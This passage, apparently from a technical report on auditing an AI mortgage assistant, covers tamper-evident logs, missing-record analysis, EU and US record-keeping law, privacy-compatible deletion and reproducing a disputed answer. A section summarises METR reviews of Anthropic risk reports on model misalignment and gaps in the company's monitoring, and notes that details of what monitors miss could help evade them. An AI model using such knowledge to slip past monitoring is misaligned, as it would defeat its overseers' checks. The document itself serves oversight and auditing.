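Publishing checkpoints reduces the need for that trust. Every hour, the bank could send the number and hash of the latest entry to its auditor or an outside timestamping service. If the recipient holds "entry 3, 20d5", nobody can later remove entry 3 or rebuild the chain with a different ending without contradicting the checkpoint. Entries made since the last checkpoint, up to about 270 answers for this assistant, remain exposed. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a commercial product that narrows this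 gap by having an outside witness sign a record of every decision. The description comes from the product's developers.

Records held by the receiving party are the only remedy in the table that can reveal an event the bank never logged. If a customer has an emailed recommendation for which the bank holds no decision record, the email proves that a record is missing. If the outside company that verifies incomes has no record of checking customer 20817, a "verified" entry in the bank's log is probably false. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes making such comparisons routine through a chained ledger that both parties to an interaction sign. The two parties can still agree on a false record, and many internal events, such as the change to the pass mark, have no receiving party.

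### Whether replaying a chain rules out truncation

Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail by replaying the hash chain, which here means recomputing every hash in order. Their checking program reports whether the chain is intact, how many entries it examined and where the first mismatch occurs. The three-entry example shows that this check can miss truncation. On the full log, such a program reports an intact chain of three entries. With entry 3 deleted, it reports an intact chain of two, and nothing in the file indicates that there should be three.

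Replay detects a missing middle and a missing beginning, the latter because entry 2 cites 7c1e where the first entry should cite "GENESIS". It can't detect a missing end unless the auditor has an expected length or final hash from elsewhere, so without one the claim is wrong. The paper's next sentence calls the timeline complete "relative to the stored log", which is accurate but much weaker, since a truncated log is also complete relative to itself. The paper also suggests anchoring the log to an outside timestamping or transparency service, which would make the stronger claim true up to the last anchor. A bank that adopts the design should treat anchoring as a requirement.

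### Hash trees

Chains are also inconvenient when an auditor wants to check a single entry. Suppose the auditor holds the final hash for March and wants to confirm that the record of the disputed answer is in that log. The bank has to supply a hash for every later entry, because each one contributes to the final hash. For a random record in a log of 200,000, that averages about 100,000 hashes, or 3.2 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

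Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, use a tree instead. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains at the top. With four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the calculation is:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

top = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the bank supplies the entry and two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the result equals the top hash that the bank published earlier, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form.

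Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Seventeen levels of pairing cover 131,072 entries and 18 cover 262,144, so a proof for one of 200,000 entries needs about 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's upper bound for their own version is twice that, because their proofs also include the path to the latest entry. Their prototype produced a 3,100-byte proof for a log of 80 million events, where a chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average. The bank could give an ombudsman the record of 3 March and prove that it belongs to the log without revealing any other customer's record.

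A tree also lets an auditor check that a later version of a log still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose the auditor holds the top hashes from March and September. The bank supplies a small set of hashes from which the auditor can compute the September value and, by treating everything after March as empty, the March value. If both match the hashes the auditor holds, no entry covered by the March hash has been changed or removed. The bank could still pass this test after replacing entries made between April and June, so the auditor needs to collect top hashes often and compare each with the next.

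The method can also prove that a search result is complete. The software marks certain entries, such as those where somebody overrode a guardrail, and every branch of the tree that contains one, and it includes the marks in the hashes. When the auditor asks for all overrides in March, the bank returns them with the top hash of every branch it left out, and the auditor can confirm that none of those branches carries a mark. This works only if the software marked the entries correctly in the first place.

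Crosby and Wallach assume that the store is completely untrustworthy, so security depends on people checking it. Whoever adds an entry must pass the resulting top hash to an auditor, and at least one auditor must be honest. Auditors must also compare their top hashes, since a dishonest operator could show each of them a different log. An operator who knows that nobody will check a particular top hash can tamper with the entries behind it without being detected. A tree, like a chain, can also contain only the entries that the software put into it.

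### Counting the missing records

Operational telemetry can reveal missing decision records because it counts requests separately. Suppose the gateway through which customers reach the assistant counted 200,000 requests in March, but the store holds only 198,600 decision records for that month. Then 1,400 records, or 0.7%, are missing.

The bank should first make sure that the two systems count the same thing. The gateway may include automatic health checks, count a browser's retry as a new request, or end the month in a different time zone. Comparing totals can also hide errors, since 1,500 missing records and 100 duplicates would produce the same difference as 1,400 missing records. It is better for the gateway to give each request an identifier and keep a short list of identifiers, times and user groups. The bank can then look for requests without a record and for records without a request,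 which may be duplicates or fabricated.

The significance of the gap depends on which requests are missing records. If the losses were even, every group of requests would lack about 0.7% of its records. To test this, the bank multiplies each group's size by 0.007 and compares the result with the number missing. It has to group the requests using the gateway's list and other independent logs, because missing records can't be used to identify their groups. The next table makes this comparison by error path, using invented figures. Each request's path comes from the suitability check's own log.

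| Path of the request | Requests | Missing if losses were even | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passed the first draft | 192,000 | 1,344 | 300 |
| Check blocked the first draft | 4,000 | 28 | 40 |
| Check timed out | 3,200 | 22 | 860 |
| Fallback skipped the check | 800 | 6 | 200 |
| All | 200,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

Three quarters of the missing records come from the 2% of requests whose first draft nobody checked. The software probably writes the record when the check returns a result, so it often writes nothing when no result arrives. The bank has lost 0.7% of its records overall, but more than a quarter of the records for these requests, whose answers are the most likely to be unsuitable.

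The 40 missing blocked drafts are harder to interpret, but they look like a second fault. At the overall rate, about 28 would be missing. For small groups, random variation is roughly the square root of the expected number, so 28 could easily be 23 or 33. Chance would produce 40 about one time in fifty, and a bank that tests dozens of groups will see a few results like that. However, the timeouts and fallbacks have inflated the overall rate. Without them, the bank is missing 340 records out of 196,000, and at that rate only about seven blocked drafts should be missing.

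The bank can run the same comparison by time. If the losses were spread evenly, about two records would be missing each hour, whereas a five-hour outage of the store would account for almost the entire gap. A cluster just after 22:47 on 1 March would raise a different suspicion. The bank might also compare user groups, such as web customers and phone app users, or customers and advisers. If one group's records are missing because an old version of the app doesn't write them, nobody can later establish whether the assistant treated that group fairly. These causes can overlap. More of the phone users' records may be missing only because their requests time out more often, so the bank should compare phone and web users within each path before blaming the app.

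Gaps in the records limit what an auditor can conclude, even when they are spread evenly. Suppose 1,986 of the stored records, or 1%, show a recommendation without an income check. If none of the missing answers broke the rule, the true violation rate is 1.0%, but if all of them did, it is 1.7%. Even if every stored record complied, the auditor could not tell whether every recommendation followed a check.

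The gateway count can also miss requests, because a request that bypasses the gateway may be absent from both lists. The model provider's invoice is another check. It shows how many calls or tokens the provider charged for, and the provider has no reason to leave any out. The bank would compare the invoice with the model calls in its records rather than the answers, because one answer may take several calls. To prevent gaps, the application can write an opening entry before it calls the model, so that a crash leaves an unfinished record instead of none. It can also hold each answer until the store confirms that it has the record. That makes the records more complete, but customers would get no answers while the store is down.

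### What the protection costs

Nian and colleagues argue that all this is practical, citing a program that two of them helped build. The program, described in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), intercepts each tool call an agent attempts and sends it to a gateway. The gateway searches the call for 22 suspicious patterns, applies the deployer's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a person. It signs a record of each decision and links the records in a hash chain, which meets the highest of the integrity levels described earlier.

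Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local deployment, the program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. It added more than 14.7 milliseconds to one call in 20, and more than 23.1 to one in 100. A model commonly takes between one and 30 seconds to reply, so a customer would not notice. The test did not cover a gateway in another building, which would add network delay, or hundreds of calls arriving at once. Yuan and colleagues list the steps they timed as extraction, the round trip to the gateway, classification and policy evaluation. Signing and chaining are not on that list, although Nian and colleagues present 8.3 milliseconds as the delay from mediation "with tamper-evident records".

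The omission probably matters little. In the *AuditWeave* tests, Nakrani measured 22.42 microseconds per chained entry over 10,000 entries, against 0.24 for adding an entry to an ordinary list. That is 93 times as long, but only about a four-hundredth of 8.3 milliseconds. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.21 seconds. Other developers report median times for adding a log entry of 21.3 microseconds in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) and 0.73 microseconds in *Governed MCP* (2026). Signing takes longer. The prototype by Crosby and Wallach handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing. This implies about half a millisecond per signature on 2009 hardware, while the bank's assistant produces one answer every 13 seconds.

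All these timings come from the systems' own developers, and Nian and colleagues say that independent replication would strengthen their case. Nakrani also reports the best of repeated runs, and the comparison with a list in memory gives little idea of how long it takes to save each entry safely to disk or send it to a separate custodian. Still, the measured times are so far below a model's response time that a tenfold error would not change the conclusion. The larger burden is likely to be the time people spend managing keys, investigating gaps and reviewing held calls. In the *AEGIS* test, six of 500 harmless calls triggered a false alarm, and a call that needs human approval can wait up to five minutes.

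### Recovering attribution when logs are missing

Sometimes an auditor has only the text, for instance because somebody pasted an answer into an email and the system that produced it kept no log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the auditor can still work out which of several agents wrote which part. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words without noticeably harming the text. An auditor who holds all the keys can score each stretch of text against each key and mark the places where the best match changes.

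With four to six agents working together in different arrangements, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models given only the text did so for less than 33%. An older statistical method that used no hidden signal reached 73% to 77%, and adapted versions of existing watermarks, which also hide a signal in the text, reached 74% to 84%. The new method therefore led the best alternative by only a few percentage points.

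A harder experiment used transcripts of failed runs in which people had already identified the agent responsible. With the agents' names intact, three existing diagnostic methods found the responsible agent in 35% to 54% of cases. After the researchers removed the names, the methods found it in 0% to 4.2% of cases without the hidden signals and 21.5% to 24.5% with them. The improvement looks large partly because a method can hardly name an agent when the transcript contains no names. Even with the signals, an auditor would blame the wrong agent or none in about three cases out of four, which is far too often to support a finding against anyone.

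The deployer must also embed the signals while the text is being generated. This requires control over how the model selects words, which a bank that rents a closed model usually doesn't have. The method also requires honest agents and somebody to keep the register of keys, and heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal. The researchers tested their own method, but not against anyone trying to remove or forge the signals.

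Most importantly, the method recovers little besides authorship. For most of the bank's 1,400 missing records, authorship was never in doubt, because the bank has only one assistant. Customers may still have the answers, but the bank cannot use them to recover the rest of the decision records, such as the drafts' scores.

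## Keeping records lawfully and opening them to auditors

The decision record for 3 March contains a customer's income, their messages and a note about a second property. Some laws require organisations to keep records like this for a minimum period, while privacy law requires them to delete personal data they no longer need. The bank also has to decide how much of the record to show an outside auditor.

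### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which are mainly those for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 12 requires these systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The text, given in the European Commission's *Article 12*, lists purposes for these logs but leaves most of their content open. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have changed substantially, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor how it operates when deployers use it.

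Article 12 prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a crowd for faces on a watchlist. Logs of these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The article prescribes no fields for a system that assesses borrowers. It also doesn't mention hashes, signatures or any other protection against tampering, so on a literal reading an editable log would comply. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks by unauthorised outsiders, but that doesn't cover the bank's own administrator.

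Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change that period. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law. Article 26(6) places matching duties on deployers.

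The bank could be both provider and deployer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* counts an organisation as the provider of an AI system if it develops the system and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds an assistant around a rented model may therefore have a provider's duties for the assistant, while the model company has separate duties for the model.

Whether the assistant is high-risk depends on what the bank intends it to do. Annex III covers systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only explains mortgages probably isn't covered, but one that works out what a customer can afford and selects loans accordingly is much closer to being covered.

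The logging duties do not apply yet. They would have started on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which its Official Journal published on 24 July. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates apply to Articles 12, 19 and 26 alike, because the amended timetable in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* covers that part of the Act as a whole. The Act did not require the bank to log anything on 3 March 2026, and may never require it to if the bank serves customers only in Britain.

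### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail Article 12 leaves out. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has listed in its Official Journal for this purpose, the Act presumes that the company meets the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, missing standards were one reason for the postponement.

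Two of these standards concern logging. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical foundation and that prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act. Neither was final in June 2026, and the European text still isn't. CEN's prEN 18229-1, titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027.

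The status of ISO/IEC 24970 is less clear, because two catalogues disagree. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, the form ISO uses for a published standard, and the European version as a final draft. In early December, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still listed the international text as a final draft. A bank that wants to cite the standard in a contract should check with ISO first. According to its abstract, the standard provides common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system.

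The European draft shows more of what regulators may expect. It covers how to choose events, how to store and protect logs, and what to tell deployers. The German engineering association VDE notes that the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as its users. Processor use and bandwidth are among the examples of loggable changes, so operational telemetry is only one part of the log. The draft also defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur, which would cover the income check that never ran on 3 March.

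For the purposes of Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system still matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An auditor could use such a log to discover that configuration 43 differed from what the bank had originally assessed, but the log might still contain too little to show whether one customer received suitable advice.

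The draft requires some logs to be kept for well over six months. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For example, a customer with a 25-year interest-only mortgage might not discover until 2051 that there is no money to repay the loan. It is arguable whether this would count as harm, because the draft defines harm as damage to health or interference with fundamental rights, although it accepts that such interference can be economic. The wording could also change before publication.

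### Two American approaches

US federal agencies must determine which AI material counts as a record. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, this depends on how an agency uses the material. The accompanying notice, *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*, is dated 21 August 2026.

Under this guidance, whether a chatbot exchange is a federal record depends on whether officials relied on the answer in a decision, circulated it or saved it in an agency system. Typing a question does not create a record by itself. Suppose two officials ask the same question and get the same answer. One glances at it to refresh their memory, and the other saves it and puts it in a briefing. Probably only the second has created a record. The same test applies to audit trails. A query history that an employee keeps for convenience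 is likely to be a personal file, while one that the agency captures and uses in an investigation is likely to be a record. The agency has not necessarily "received" text that merely sits in ChatGPT or Claude.

The approach spares agencies from storing every idle query, but the use that makes something a record can come weeks after the software produced it. By then, the prompt an auditor needs may be gone. Agencies may also destroy "intermediary" records once they have created the record that follows from them. An agency that puts prompts in that category keeps the finished document but loses the evidence of how the AI contributed to it. Agencies can avoid this by deciding in advance which prompts to keep. The guidance gives the example of requiring staff to save the prompts they use to search for documents under freedom of information law, in case the agency later has to describe the search.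 The guidance covers only records law, not privacy, security or disclosure in lawsuits.

US bank regulators publish guidance on model risk, which covers how a bank should validate, monitor and audit the models it relies on. Ren and colleagues report that the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 and a companion bulletin replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, and that both exclude generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving. A US bank therefore can't use SR 26-2 to decide what to record about a mortgage assistant.

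Other duties still apply. Under Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on discrimination in lending, a lender must generally keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling the applicant the outcome. This applies whatever software the lender uses, although a chat that never leads to an application may fall outside the rule. Securities brokers have stricter rules on storage. Rule 17a-4 lets them choose between storage that nobody can overwrite or erase and a system that tracks every change and can recreate the original. Article 12 leaves out this kind of protection. Even so, Ren and colleagues point out that the existing trail of orders shows what a trading agent bought or sold but no longer shows why.

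### How long the mortgage records must last

If the bank voluntarily adopted the AI Act's six-month minimum and treated it as a deletion date, it would delete the record of the disputed answer on 3 September, and a customer who complained the next day would be too late. The records needed to understand that answer would already be gone.

| Record | Date | Deleted after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of configuration 41, with a pass mark of 0.80 | 9 December | 9 June |
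| Conversation behind the note about a second property | 12 January | 12 July |
| Removal of the income-check instruction | 24 February | 24 August |
| Lowering of the pass mark to 0.70 | 1 March | 1 September |
| The disputed answer | 3 March | 3 September |

A reviewer who opened the case on 2 September would find the answer but could no longer trace the stored note to what the customer had typed, or prove who had approved the original pass mark. The bank should therefore keep each supporting record for at least as long as any answer that depends on it. If a configuration stays live for a year, its record needs to be kept much longer than the record of any single conversation.

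How long a firm keeps these records should depend on how long customers have to complain. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service can generally consider a complaint made up to six years after the event, or later if the customer complains within three years of when they should have realised there was a problem.

Privacy is a better reason than storage space to delete the records early. Six years of records would take only about 460 gigabytes, but they would include every customer's messages, when only a few customers will ever complain. The bank could keep recommendations for the full six years and delete questions about branch opening hours after a few months. But a recommendation phrased as a casual remark could be misclassified and deleted too early.

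Once the customer complains, the bank should place a legal hold on the case, which suspends deletion of anything relevant to the dispute. The hold should cover the answer, the January conversation, the February rate sheet, the configuration history and the gateway's list of requests. It can't recover anything the bank has already deleted. It also doesn't bind the model's provider or the company that verifies incomes, so the bank has to ask both to preserve their records, preferably under a contract that requires them to do so.

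### Personal data in a log that nobody can alter

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which Britain retained in similar form, lets organisations hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it. Possible use in a dispute is too vague a purpose to justify logging everything. If the bank has worked backwards from a draft finding, it can name the rule that each field serves. For example, it needs the customer's stated income, but probably not the line on an uploaded payslip that shows a trade union subscription.

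Much of the record, including the standing instructions and product passages, contains no personal data, so the bank can keep it for decades.

People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. Suppose the customer had asked the bank in June to delete everything the assistant had stored about them. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data needed to meet a legal duty or defend a legal claim, so the bank could probably have kept its record of the March advice. It would have had a much weaker case for leaving the note about the second property in the assistant's memory, where it could influence another answer. The sensible response would have been to remove the note from the live memory and keep the logged copy where few people could read it.

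Where no exception applies, the bank has to delete text from a log whose design exposes deletions. If the hash chain contains the text itself, removing it causes the same mismatch as tampering. The bank can avoid this by keeping personal content outside the chain:

1. For each answer, the software generates a random key and encrypts the personal content with it.
2. It puts the encrypted content in ordinary storage and the key in a separate service.
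3. It adds the answer's identifier, the time and a hash of the encrypted content to the chain.
4. To erase the content, the bank destroys every copy of the key and adds an entry with the date, the reason and the person who approved it.

After this the chain still verifies, but nobody can read the content. The bank can keep a separate key for each answer, since 32-byte keys for 200,000 answers a month take up 6.4 megabytes. With one key per customer, erasing a trivial chat would destroy the mortgage advice as well. The hash should cover the encrypted text because short facts are easy to guess. Someone who found a hash of the customer's unencrypted income could hash the 200 multiples of £1,000 up to £200,000 until one matched.

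Deletable keys also let a wrongdoer destroy evidence while appearing to follow the rules. If the engineer who lowered the pass mark could delete a key and record the deletion as a privacy request, an auditor would find nothing wrong with the chain. Somebody outside the development team should therefore approve each deletion, and the bank should keep proof that the request was genuine. The scheme also fails if readable copies survive elsewhere, such as in a debugging trace or an email attachment.

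The next table compares this scheme with other ways of limiting what the bank keeps or shows. It also includes legal holds, which instead require the bank to preserve records.

| Method | What happens | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | Software removes chosen details before writing the record | The removed details, permanently |
| Deletable keys | The bank destroys the key to an answer's personal content | The content, though an auditor can still establish that the record existed and when |
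| Tiered access | Each reader sees only the fields their task requires | None, but a reader may miss a connection to a hidden field |
| Legal hold | The bank suspends deletion during a dispute | None that still exists, at a cost to the privacy of everyone in the held records |
| Zero retention | The provider deletes the prompt and output after replying | The provider's copy, which could have confirmed the bank's |

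Redaction is the crudest of these methods, because the bank has to choose what to remove before it knows what a dispute will be about. Removing sums of money would protect customers' financial details, but it would also remove the £58,000 figure that the assistant sent to the calculator. Replacing names and account numbers with consistent codes preserves more of the evidence, because an auditor can still link a check to a recommendation.

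Tiered access suits material that is confidential for commercial or security reasons. The assistant's standing instructions may contain lending strategy, and a broker who knew the suitability check's wording and pass mark could coach customers to pass it. The bank can give the customer their own messages and the answer, give the complaint handler those plus the retrieved documents and check results, and reserve the full instructions for the auditor.

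A bank may choose a zero-retention service to protect its customers. The bank's own record then becomes the only copy of what passed between the bank and the model. The choice also conflicts with the advice to secure a right to have the provider look up a response months later, unless the provider keeps the response's identifier, time and model version and discards only the text. The contract should therefore distinguish between content and these other details.

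### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can override a company's deletion policy. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to examine how ChatGPT used their journalism in its answers. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users chose to delete and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase.

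OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. It objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users uninvolved in the lawsuit, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI said the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most developers who used its models, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements. Those agreements protected customers' data better than a deletion policy did, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

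In October, the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

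The case suggests that the bank should be able to hold records selectively. The order was probably so broad partly because nobody could tell in advance which deleted chats contained the publishers' work. The bank's records have customer numbers, product names and configuration numbers, so it could offer a court the records of one customer, or of everyone who received advice under configuration 43, and let normal deletion continue for the rest. If the bank uses deletable keys, the hold has to preserve those too, since encrypted text would be unreadable without its key.

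Removing identities before disclosing records works less well for some audits. It does little harm when the question is how often a chatbot reproduces newspaper articles. But in the mortgage complaint, the customer's circumstances are the evidence, so removing identifying details could remove evidence too.

### What outside auditors need to see

Article 21 of the AI Act lets a competent authority demand the logs of a high-risk system, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on such a system. A private auditor hired by the bank has only the access that the contract provides.

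To audit the mortgage assistant, the auditor first needs the gateway's full list of requests to choose their own sample. If the bank picks 50 answers for them, they learn nothing about the other 199,950 that month. For the sampled answers, the auditor needs the original decision records rather than summaries, the history of configurations and approvals, and the hashes that somebody outside the bank received at the time. They also need to question staff and ask the income-checking company directly for its log, and they need the right to state in their finding what the bank withheld.

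A recent review of a risk report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how much withheld material can matter. Anthropic removes some passages from its risk reports before publishing them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines one section of the August 2026 report using the internal version. The section covers the danger that models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers, who work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, offered a best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples omitted from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

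The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, but outsiders could read it without seeing the examples that lowered the reviewers' opinion of the monitoring. A bank could give an auditor a similarly incomplete picture by sharing its guardrail policy but withholding the list of drafts that no guardrail checked.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They relied solely on the internal report, which Anthropic wrote, and could not search the underlying logs for failures the report left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording and improved one part of their method but did not change their conclusions.

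Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team wider access, similar to an employee's, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argues that evaluators need to be expert in assessing advanced models and independent of the company, which includes holding no equity in it. It says it won't simply publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

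The first results show that an auditor can see much more than it can publish. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that might help other developers advance faster. Under the terms, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

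A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Here too, the public and private versions of the report gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version put the acceleration of research at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but gave readers little indication of how close that estimate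 was to two.

These are reviews of a model developer's risk assessments, so they apply to a bank's assistant only by analogy, but the objections to access are much the same. Details of what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it, competitors could exploit the bank's instructions, and each additional reader of customers' files adds to the risk of a leak. These are good reasons not to publish the records, but weaker reasons to refuse an auditor who is bound to confidentiality and reads them on the bank's own computers.

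Confidential access leaves the public relying on the auditor's word, and a company that can choose its auditors and end their access has some influence over them. The terms of publication therefore matter almost as much as access. If a company can veto publication of a review, outsiders may never learn that the review took place. Readers at least know how much they are taking on trust if the company can only redact and the auditor can disclose whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material. The bank's contract could rule out a veto and limit redaction to named categories, such as customers' identities and guardrail settings. The auditor could also keep a hash of every record they inspected, to show whether the bank later produced a different version. If the records are encrypted, the hashes reveal nothing useful about customers.

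## Reconstructing one disputed answer

In September the bank's reviewer has the complaint, the decision record of 3 March and the configuration history. The reviewer first identifies the exact output in dispute, then verifies the records, rebuilds the timeline, checks each policy, replays the answer, tests other explanations, and states the finding and its limits. Replay comes late because the records alone can establish that the assistant broke a rule, and because the reviewer has to know what input the assistant received before running it again.

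### From the complaint to the first verdicts

The customer complains about "the mortgage you told me to take", but the conversation contains several answers. The reviewer identifies the one sent at 14:12:19, compares it with the copy the customer saved, and writes down the disputed recommendation, an interest-only mortgage of £240,000 for someone with no confirmed way of repaying it. This description, written before any replay, also defines what will count as the same mistake.

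To verify the record, the reviewer recomputes its hash, compares it with the value an outsider received in March, and finds the same request in the gateway's list. The reviewer also notes that the record lacks the second draft's suitability score and the seed, the number from which software generates its random choices.

The entries for this answer come from several systems with their own clocks, so their timestamps may not show the true order of events. If the calculator's clock runs ten seconds fast, its result will seem to arrive after the answer that quotes it. Identifiers that link each request to its response show the order more reliably. Even a correct order shows little about causes. Wang and colleagues exclude temporal order from their list of relations between steps because one step can follow another without depending on it. They make an exception for software that starts a step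 in response to an event, because it can log that link directly. The record can therefore establish that the block on draft 1 triggered draft 2, but not that the stored note about a second property produced the recommendation.

Extending the timeline back a day shows that the rate sheet of 24 February, which offered interest-only loans at 4.1%, was already out of date. The product team had issued a new sheet on 2 March with a rate of 4.6%, but nobody loaded it into the assistant's index until April.

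The reviewer can now check the bank's four structural policies.

| Rule | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An income check precedes any recommendation | "Not run" in the decision record; no entry for this customer in the outside company's log | Violated |
| The bank had cleared every retrieved document for customers | Clearance of the February rate sheet ended on 2 March | Violated |
| The required risk warning appears in the answer | Prescribed wording in the delivered text and in the customer's copy | Complied |
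| Someone with authority had approved the configuration in force | No approval for configuration 43 | Violated |

A person has to judge whether the advice was suitable. Suppose an experienced mortgage adviser reads the record and judges the advice unsuitable because "might sell the flat by then" is not a repayment plan. The bank could compensate the customer at this point, since none of these verdicts depends on what caused the answer. It keeps investigating because it doesn't yet know what to repair. Fixing the rate sheet would be wasted effort if the assistant would have recommended the same loan even with a correct sheet.

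### Why the same input can give different answers

Rerunning the recorded input once shows very little about how a disputed answer arose, because the output can vary between runs. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. At zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

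In practice it often doesn't. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* how it had sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

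The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its fastest routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A customer's answer therefore depends very slightly on how busy the server was. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can determine which one is chosen, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a server generating ordinary text computes exactly the same results whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests, so the variation does not come from parallel processors finishing in an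 unpredictable order, as engineers often assume.

To fix this, the company rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Work in 2026 has made this faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that the server also chooses between routines according to its load, and two routines that compute the same sum can round it differently. With one popular serving program on its standard settings, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The built-in deterministic modes of two such programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Xin and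 colleagues kept the fast routines and fixed only the few values that determine the choice between them, which reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times that of the standard settings. They tested two models, each on four graphics chips, and tuned their system to the load.

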